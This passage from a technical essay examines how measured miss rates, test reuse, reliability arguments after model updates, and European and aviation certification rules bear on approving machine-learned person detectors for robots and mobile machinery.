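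A team can also mislead itself without looking at any images, by testing one version after another and stopping at the first pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 approaches without a miss. If ten versions are all this bad and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, and with 20 versions it is 64%. Using fresh images for each version would not remove this bias, because every test is another chance to pass by luck.

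One remedy is to decide on the number of attempts in advance. A team that plans up to 20 can allow each a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass instead of 5%, which raises the requirement from 299 approaches without a miss to 597. The team can reuse the same 597 approaches for every attempt if the developers learn only that a version failed, not how many people it missed or who they were. The developers need separate images for finding weaknesses. The longer test also rejects more good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 55% of the time.

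*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to ask more detailed questions of the same hidden data. A program holds the hidden data and compares each result on them with the result on the training data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added. In one experiment the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Repeated use of an ordinary hidden set produced an apparent accuracy of 63%, while the protected set correctly gave about 50%. The method limits the number of questions and makes the answers less precise. Noise of half a percentage point hardly matters when the error is 13 points, but it would hide the difference between a miss rate of 0.1% and one of 0.5%.

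Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old sets. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between detectors than for a safety case, which depends on the miss rate itself, because the error rates did not carry over to the new test sets.

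Developers who accept several updates in a row can measure the total gain by adding up a cautious estimate for each update or by comparing the latest version directly with the first. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) shows that the direct comparison can be much tighter, because it deducts one margin of error instead of one for every update. Suppose five updates each appear to raise the share of people detected by one percentage point, with a margin of 0.8 points. The cautious estimate for each is 0.2 points, so adding them up guarantees a total gain of only one point. If a direct comparison showed a gain of five points with a margin of 1.5, it would guarantee 3.5. The paper's margin also allows for every sequence of accepted and rejected updates that could have occurred, so reusing the benchmark still widens the margin.

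### When an older version's record counts

Even a good retest may be short compared with the old version's record. If that version worked for a year without a miss, it seems wasteful to ignore the record because of a minor update. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much the record can contribute. Their argument has three premises, here with figures from one of their examples:

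- The assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on at most one demand in 1,000.
- The assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.
- The new version has handled a number of independent demands without a failure.

Many sets of beliefs are consistent with these premises. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the highest expected failure probability any of them allows, where "expected" means averaged over all the rates the assessor considers possible.

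| Failure-free demands on the new version | 90% confident that it is no worse | Certain that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

A few tests help a great deal because they quickly rule out a new version that fails almost every time. But the worst case never falls below 0.001, however long the new version works without failing. The premises allow the new version to be only as good as the old one, whose failure rate could be exactly one in 1,000. A lower figure requires evidence that the old version may have been much better than its bound. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 demands without a failure bring the worst case down to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, but that assumption would be unreasonable for a person detector with known misses.

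Even if an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic to update beliefs about the old version with the new test results. The improvement may have turned very bad possibilities into moderately bad ones, which a test is less likely to expose. In one example by Littlewood and colleagues, the worst case after 100,000 failure-free demands is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times what the simple update gives.

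Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, examine where confidence in an improvement can come from. For some changes, the design itself is almost enough to justify that confidence. If the developers add an independent monitor that can stop the arm, the new system should fail only on approaches where the old one also failed, unless the monitor interferes with something else. Lowering the detection threshold has a similar effect on misses but causes more false alarms. Retraining is more like fixing a bug, which is intended to remove known failures but sometimes introduces new ones. Salako and colleagues would limit confidence in such a change according to how often similar fixes have reduced reliability.

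A company could keep such a record for retraining. *BRIDGE* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the false-improvement rate, as the share of accepted updates that make a model worse. A more cautious version of this rate counts every accepted update as false unless the benefit is clear. The paper's experiments cover models for tabular data, so their results can't give a rate for camera-based detectors.

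Beyond a certain point, a longer failure-free record for the old version makes the new version harder to approve. Salako and colleagues consider a claim of at most one failure in 100 million runs, where a run could be a mile driven by a self-driving car. Assessing the new version by itself would take 75.5 million failure-free runs. With 95% confidence that the new version is an improvement, the old version's record helps most at around 500 million failure-free runs and helps less after that. Such a long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the premises allow the new version to be bad in exactly the case where the old one was excellent.

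The same reasoning can apply when the system stays the same and its operational design domain changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer operation, where the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, a useful but modest reduction in the summer evidence needed. The paper leaves changes to the software for future work.

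### Better on average, worse for some

The weakest premise for a retrained detector is that it is no worse. Take the earlier example in which a detector missed 50 of 9,500 standing workers and 100 of 500 crouching ones, and suppose that retraining has these invented results:

| Group | Approaches | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9,500 | 50 | 10 |
| Crouching | 500 | 100 | 120 |
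| All | 10,000 | 150 | 130 |

The new version lowers the overall miss rate from 1.5% to 1.3%, but it misses 24% of crouching workers instead of 20%. If the factory introduces a task for which 30% of people crouch, the new version will miss 7.3% of people overall, compared with 6.4% for the old one. The argument that the new version is an improvement, which was correct for the original mix of tasks, would then no longer hold.

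Littlewood and colleagues compare a single failure probability for each version, so their mathematics doesn't rule this out. Developers can apply the argument to each group separately, but they then need evidence about both versions for every group, including groups nobody has thought to define. It helps to run both versions on the same approaches and examine every person whom only the new one misses. In this example, there would be at least 20 such people, all of them crouching.

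The models also assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao found that this assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. A year of approaches by the same few workers is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent approaches. Confidence also falls over a series of updates. If a team is 95% confident that each of ten updates did no harm, and the chances are independent, it can be only 60% confident that none of them did. Comparing the new version directly with the last fully tested one avoids that loss.

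A team may not need full confidence immediately. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) aim for more moderate confidence, because nobody can show that a self-driving car is as safe as a good human driver before extensive use. The robot arm could likewise run at low speed after an update while the developers collect new evidence.

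### Updating the argument itself

New evidence is useful only if someone connects it to the claims it affects. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) propose a life cycle for making these connections, developed mainly at TU Braunschweig. They want developers to build the safety argument and the system together, instead of following the common practice of writing the argument at the end of a project from whatever documents exist.

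The life cycle has three phases. In *baselining*, developers choose a general argument pattern. During *evolution*, they fill in its blanks, remove parts that don't apply and add missing claims. *Continuous maintenance* begins when the system enters service. The developers then watch safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each attached to a claim. If a measurement crosses its limit, they look for the cause and then correct an assumption or limit, change the structure of the argument, or revise the general pattern for future projects.

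Loba and colleagues illustrate this with automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snow. One claim is that the truck recognises snowfall correctly, and its indicator is the false-negative rate for snowfall detection. If the rate is too high, the developers may find that they set the limit wrongly. They may also have to add a sensor or restrict the ODD, and then change the argument to match. The pattern in the example also has a gap, because it covers detecting that the truck has left its ODD but has no claim that the truck then performs a safe manoeuvre.

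The example illustrates the process but doesn't test whether it catches outdated claims sooner than current practice. Letting a team correct a limit after an indicator has crossed it also invites the same abuse as letting it change a target after a failed test, so the team should have to justify the new limit based on the hazard. Someone also has to measure the indicator. In a factory, there is no automatic record of the people the detector misses, though the developers could count those whom a laser scanner detects and the detector doesn't.

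### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn indicators of this kind into numbers. They use subjective logic, the calculus with a separate value for uncertainty that *CUBICS* applies to each driving situation. Here, an "opinion" about a claim has three parts, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, they are:

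- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A fourth number, the base rate, is the share of the uncertainty that counts in the claim's favour when someone needs a single probability. It is usually one half.

The application is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

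Each update first combines the new evidence with the old, which amounts to adding the counts. If there were violations, it then applies a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief. The following example uses invented counts and assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the update (95 for, 3 against) | 0.950 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
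| Indicator (8 good frames, 2 violations) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the counts (103 for, 5 against) | 0.936 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Claim after the penalty | 0.780 | 0.202 | 0.018 |

Adding the counts barely changes the belief, but the penalty then moves a sixth of it to disbelief. Under the same assumption, belief would return to 0.95 after 38 windows without a violation, which take 38 seconds at ten frames a second.

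Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator and present three scenarios. Belief fell when there were violations and rose when there were none, while a short night-time scenario left more uncertainty. These results show that the calculation behaves as intended, but not that a fall in belief predicts accidents or that a high value means the car is safe. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car wouldn't have.

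A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate the indicator, so belief in the detector's performance would rise. The monitor also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so an empty road strengthens the claim that the detector finds cones. Both problems would be serious for the robot arm, since most images of a factory hall may show nobody near it. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although one worker may crouch in the same place through several of them. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want to relax this assumption and acknowledge that the limits may need extensive tuning.

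A more basic objection is that the result looks like a probability but no longer is one. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from the standard rules of probability so that a violation has an immediate effect. That is reasonable for an alarm, but a belief of 0.78 doesn't mean that the claim has a 78% chance of being true, and comparing it with a target for failures per hour would be a mistake. Burton and Herd's earlier caution about calculated confidence also applies, because the starting opinion and the added uncertainty depend partly on judgement.

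The method is more convincing for deciding when people should investigate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting when disbelief passes a limit, and waiting until a drop has lasted some time so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. A robot arm that protects people should slow down during that wait. If the investigation leads to retraining, the counts collected so far describe the old version, and the developers have to decide again how much of that evidence to carry over to the new one.

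## What certifiers accept as evidence

Developers collect this evidence to convince people who may be making quite different decisions, all loosely called "certification". A laboratory may find that a detector passed a set of trials, a manufacturer may declare that a robot arm complies with the law, and an assessor may conclude that the arm is safe enough for one particular hall.

| | Product test | Conformity assessment | Judgement on a safety case |
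|---|---|---|---|
| What someone examines | A sample of the product, in set trials | The design, the documents and often a specimen | The argument, the evidence and the counter-claims |
| Who decides | A test laboratory | The manufacturer, sometimes together with an authorised outside body | An assessor, regulator or customer who did not build the system |
| Conclusion | The sample passed these trials | The product meets the legal requirements | The risk is acceptable for a given use in given conditions |

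A detector can pass a laboratory test without having the documents that the law requires. If a robot arm's manufacturer assumed that people would approach it once every 50 hours, the arm may be too dangerous for an assembly station where they approach it 20 times an hour, even if it complies with the law.

### The German test for person detection

DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of the German Social Accident Insurance, has published a test for camera systems that detect people around construction and farm machines. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026) has applied since 1 February 2026. Passing the test is a precondition for a work safety award from BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry.

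The machine stands still on flat ground with the camera system mounted on it. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands in at least 20 positions in the area where the system has to give a warning, including three at the shortest distance and three at the longest. The person takes each position once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without them. At the three nearest positions, the person stands upright in all three orientations (facing the camera, sideways and facing away). At the others, the person takes two postures chosen at random from six, which combine standing or kneeling with the same three orientations.

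The testers cover the sensor before each trial and then uncover it, so the system has to detect the person without having tracked them as they walked into position.

In another series of tests, the person stands in at least ten positions behind a pillar, board or similar object that hides about a third of the body. The testers vary which part it hides. They also spot-check whether the system works in artificial light and with the camera mounted higher or lower.

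The system passes only if it detects the person and gives a warning in every trial. It must also never report a person when the testers put out a cylinder about 45 centimetres wide and 90 centimetres tall. They place the cylinder in at least ten positions, once in the colour of a high-visibility vest and once without it, so a detector that only looked for neon fabric would fail.

Detection must take no more than 300 milliseconds, although the testers can use the detection time given in the manufacturer's documents. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time.

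### What a pass can exclude

GS-BAU-71 gives no total number of trials, and its wording allows more than one count. The lowest count is one trial for each combination of position and clothing. Counting each posture separately fits the wording better and more than doubles the number of trials for a person in full view. If all n trials are independent and succeed, the exact zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

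| Series | How to count | Trials | Highest error rate compatible with a pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | Position and clothing | 20 × 2 = 40 | 7.2% |
| Person in full view | Position, clothing and posture | 3 × 3 × 2 + 17 × 2 × 2 = 86 | 3.4% |
| Person partly hidden | Position and clothing | 10 × 2 = 20 | 13.9% |
| Person partly hidden | Position, clothing and three orientations | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | 4.9% |
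| Cylinder (false alarms) | Position and colour | 10 × 2 = 20 | 13.9% |

These are minimum numbers, since the testers can add positions.

If the 86 trials were a random sample of approaches to a robot arm, a pass would be compatible with a miss rate of 3.4% per approach. Even in the closed-off cell, with one approach every 50 hours, that rate would mean 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, almost seven times the upper limit for PL a, the lowest Performance Level. Supporting PL d in that cell would take about 60,000 approaches without a miss.

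The test is much better at rejecting poor detectors. A detector that misses the person in 10% of trials would pass all 86 about once in 8,600 attempts. The rule is also hard for manufacturers to meet. A detector with a 1% miss rate would fail more often than it passed. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector would have to miss the person in fewer than about one trial in 1,700.

But the trials are not a random sample of real working conditions. The testers spread the positions over the warning area, whereas real workers gather where there is work to do. The machine doesn't move, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. The person wears ordinary clothes, with or without a vest. The trials don't require anyone to lie on the ground, bend over or carry a large box. They do include kneeling, which is useful because unusual poses were one of the weaknesses that Kurzidem and colleagues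 found.

DGUV Test also sets no minimum number of test persons. If one person completes all 86 trials, the results show very little about how detection varies between people. If a detector persistently misses 5% of people, a test with one randomly chosen person has a 95% chance of including none of them, however many positions that person stands in. The bounds in the table are therefore the most anyone could claim under favourable assumptions, and it is sensible that a pass under GS-BAU-71 doesn't come with a miss rate.

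### Warning systems and protective systems

GS-BAU-71 is a test for systems that warn the driver. It follows the general rules in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (GS-BAU-70, 2026). GS-BAU-70 also covers stationary machines and sorts assistance systems into five classes, from A to E.

A person-recognition warning belongs to class B. It only supports the driver, who keeps full responsibility, and it doesn't need a Performance Level. A class C system can brake the machine by itself, but the user can override it and the machine's safety concept doesn't depend on it. Class C systems must account for functional safety but don't need a Performance Level either.

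In class D, the safety concept does depend on the system, so the system has to meet all applicable functional safety requirements, such as those of ISO 13849-1. GS-BAU-70 doesn't cover class E, which contains fully automated systems that the user can't override.

A detector that stops the robot arm to protect workers would be in at least class D. Passing the GS-BAU-71 trials could be part of its evidence but wouldn't be enough. DGUV Test also notes that assistance systems are not meant to replace protective devices that a standard requires.

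A warning system can be worth having even if it misses a few people in a hundred, since a missed person is in danger only if the driver overlooks them too. The benefit is smaller if the system and the driver miss someone for the same reason, such as a pile of earth hiding a kneeling worker, or if drivers look around less because they trust the warning.

GS-BAU-70 allows the use of measured rates but specifies no rate that a product must reach. Testers must set reliability criteria for each product, which can include the sensor's detection rate, the number of repetitions and the conditions to test. They examine details such as program code only in justified cases, so a pass is mainly evidence of how the product behaved and may provide no information about the training data.

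### Retesting a modified product

GS-BAU-71 has a "difference test" for products that have already passed. If the manufacturer modifies individual assemblies, the testers examine only the differences from the version first tested, and they choose the scope of the test based on the changes.

This works well for a new bracket or a louder buzzer. But a retrained model is in effect a new component, so it makes sense to repeat the full set of trials. Running all 86 at two minutes each would take less than three hours, so there is little reason to run fewer.

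The system must also display which software version is active. Without this, a site manager couldn't tell whether the detector on an excavator is the version that passed.

If a trial reveals a critical deviation, the manufacturer has to modify the product and prove that the problem is gone. This gives a weak detector more chances to pass, especially if the testers repeat only the failed trial. The manufacturer could add training images of a person kneeling at the same position in the same vest, and pass without improving the detector much elsewhere. A retest with new positions and a different person would be more informative.

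### EU machinery law from January 2027

A manufacturer who wants to sell the robot arm in Europe needs a conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines can assess conformity themselves, but for some categories they have to involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

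Two of those categories concern machine learning. One is safety components, sold separately, that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other is machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, for which the compulsory assessment covers only those systems.

The manufacturer can choose from three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documents and a specimen, carries out tests, and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. In the other two, the notified body either approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system or examines a single machine. In every case, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it.

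The Machinery Regulation sets no permitted failure rate. One of its essential requirements is that errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", which, read literally, could rule out any detector that sometimes misses people. However, where the state of the art can't meet an objective, the general principles require the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. They also require a risk assessment based on the probability and severity of injury. A measured miss rate can support that assessment, but the manufacturer and the notified body have to judge whether the rate is low enough.

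For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documents must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. Much of an AMLAS safety case would fit in these documents, though the law doesn't require anyone to arrange the material as an argument.

The rules also require the control system to log the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and to keep each entry for five years after the upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. These records would help an investigator after an accident, but if the detector overlooked someone, they may not show that anyone was there.

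After a type-examination, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the modification needs additional approval. Retraining a person detector would almost certainly count as such a modification. The position is less clear if a factory retrains the detector itself. The factory takes on the manufacturer's duties only for a "substantial modification", which must create a new hazard or increase a risk and also require certain additional protective measures. A retrained model that misses more crouching workers increases the risk, but the factory may not know that it does.

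### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A model that keeps learning in service clearly has it. The dispute is about models trained in advance, whose weights then stay fixed until the next update.

The Machinery Regulation's wording favours a narrow reading of "self-evolving" that would exclude frozen detectors, which are not intended to change. The term suggests something that changes by itself, and the regulation's general principles refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour after the machine reaches the market.

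The Danish Technological Institute, a notified body, takes the broader view. Its working definition, in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, is software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether the training happens before or during operation. Its example is a safety camera that detects people around robots. The testing company Intertek also considers, in *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, that models with fixed parameters may count. Both organisations sell services to manufacturers who need such assessments, so they have an interest in how broad the definition is.

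There are still good reasons for their reading. The Machinery Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, even during a learning phase. A person detector that retrained itself in service could hardly comply, so the narrow reading would leave few products in the two categories. Two of the criteria for compulsory assessment, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, also apply to frozen models. The broad reading seems to fit the purpose of the law better than the narrow one does, though it seems to fit the wording less well.

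The consequences depend on how the manufacturer sells the detector, because protective devices that detect people are also on a second list. Manufacturers may assess products on that list without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that creates a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published its reference. Industrial robots themselves are on neither list.

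| Product | If a frozen model counts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately as a protective device | Notified body compulsory | Notified body compulsory unless harmonised standards or EU specifications cover everything relevant |
| Detector that the robot's manufacturer builds into the arm | Notified body compulsory for the learned system | Manufacturer can assess the arm alone |

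For detectors sold separately, the definition may make little difference at first. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards cover the new requirements only partly, especially on AI. The Commission had already asked the European standards organisations in January 2025 to cover AI-powered safety features, according to its *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The definition matters most to a robot manufacturer who builds in a detector and would prefer to assess it alone.

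Certificates under the old directive remain valid until they expire. But the European Commission expects products to meet any new AI safety requirements that apply to them, and a manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

Official guidance could settle how authorities interpret the term, although it wouldn't bind a court. The Commission's guide to the Regulation is still incomplete. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, so the leader of the responsible subgroup had written a basic proposal for the others to comment on.

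On 5 November, the expert group approved four chapters, on protection against corruption of control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None deals with AI. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page by a supplier of compliance software, reported on 11 November that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The page also said that one joint position paper had asked to postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after the guidance is complete.

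### AI requirements by August 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied to AI safety components in machinery. To avoid two overlapping sets of rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act for products governed mainly by their own sector's law. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will therefore not apply directly to the robot arm.

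The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Measured failure rates could become more important if the Commission adopts an equivalent rule for machinery, because the manufacturer of a person detector would have to publish an accuracy figure. Buyers could then ask whether the testers counted people in images or whole approaches to the machine, and which people they included. But a duty to declare accuracy doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the detector.

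Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those for the AI Act. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system that complies with the relevant ones is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on such systems. For about a year and a half from January 2027, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components before the requirements specific to those components apply. They can still refuse a certificate under the general requirements, but two bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

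### Aviation: levels of rigour instead of failure rates

Aviation authorities approve conventional software without asking for its failure rate. The main guidance is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Developers assign the software a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives they must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

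Reaching an assurance level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not enter one for the software in a fault tree as they would for a relay. This is partly because software faults are systematic, and partly because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate the rates required for the most dangerous failures. The authorities accept rigour instead because they have decades of experience with what it achieves.

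A trained network fits some of these objectives badly. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no single weight fulfils the requirement to detect a No Entry sign. At the stricter levels, they also measure whether the tests have exercised every part of the code. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every image, so a handful of images can exercise all the code without revealing which signs the network misses. Pai departs from normal practice in response to the same difficulty, by giving the learned component of a runway-sign alert a failure probability.

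The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It would require applicants to specify how well the learned component performs and link that performance to the system's safety assessment. The developers of the sign alert, for example, would have to explain what its accuracy score means for the probability of a missed sign and for the aircraft.

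EASA intends the measurement to supplement control over the process. Its approach, which it calls learning assurance, also covers the choice of data, the training and the verification. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Aviation also keeps its own approval system under EU law. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, but the same authorities still approve aircraft.

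### Cars and the general specification

The car industry has two complementary documents. ISO/PAS 8800 guides a team building an AI component for a road vehicle through a cycle of requirements, data, tests and added measures. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. The American organisation UL first published this standard in 2020.

UL 4600 lists the subjects a safety case has to address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum crash rate. Developers have to choose their own criteria and defend them, and the assessor judges whether the argument covers everything it should. This makes UL 4600 flexible enough for new technology, but two vehicles that conform may have very different crash rates. Conforming to it doesn't give anyone permission to put a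 car on the road, which is a decision for the authorities.

ISO and IEC have been turning their 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI into a cross-industry specification for learned safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is planned in three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. A common set of requirements would help the manufacturer of the robot arm and the notified body agree on what evidence is adequate. It would not by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU, because only harmonised standards and the EU's own specifications do that.

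### Whether measured rates should carry certification

Certifiers and researchers disagree about how much weight to give a measured failure rate. One view is that it should be the main evidence for a learned component, because whether workers get hurt depends on how often the detector misses them, and a careful development process is only indirect evidence of that. Engineers have much less experience with training data and network design than with conventional software, so two teams could follow the same process and produce detectors with very different miss rates.

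Supporters can also point to useful targets that are within reach, such as the German train project's failure rate of 1% per demand. A published failure rate, with its units and test conditions, would let a buyer compare two products, which the buyer couldn't do knowing only that both followed a standard.

The opposing view is that measured rates can only supplement process evidence and conventional safeguards. Burton does not expect direct measurement to be enough, and Thomas and Conrad do not expect a learned component to reach a high level of safety integrity by itself. Even Thumm and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient to meet their hourly bound.

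Their side has the stronger case when the target is demanding. At the assembly station, with 20 approaches an hour, supporting PL d would take 60 million independent approaches without a miss. A measured rate also applies to only one version of the detector and one mix of people, and it does not cover situations the testers left out. If approval depended mainly on a single number, manufacturers would have a reason to choose easy test scenes. The Fraunhofer researchers chose difficult scenes, and could have reported a much lower miss rate by using easier ones, without improving the detector.

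Process evidence doesn't guarantee that the data covers every relevant scene. A team can document every step of its data collection and still never photograph a worker in a fire protection suit. But the documentation lets an outsider see how the team chose the scenes and ask what is missing. A certifier therefore needs process evidence to interpret the measured failure rate, even where the rate is the main evidence.

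How much a measured failure rate can justify also depends on what happens when the detector fails. A modest test may be enough if a miss only means that a driver gets no warning, but the certifier needs far stronger evidence if a robot arm keeps moving towards a person and nothing else can stop it.

The manufacturer doesn't have to give the certifier a failure rate for the AI detector if a conventional device, such as a laser scanner that meets PL d, performs the safety function and the detector can never overrule it. If the detector can cancel the scanner's stop to let carts through, the scanner no longer protects anyone the detector mistakes for a cart, and the certifier needs to know how often the detector makes that mistake.
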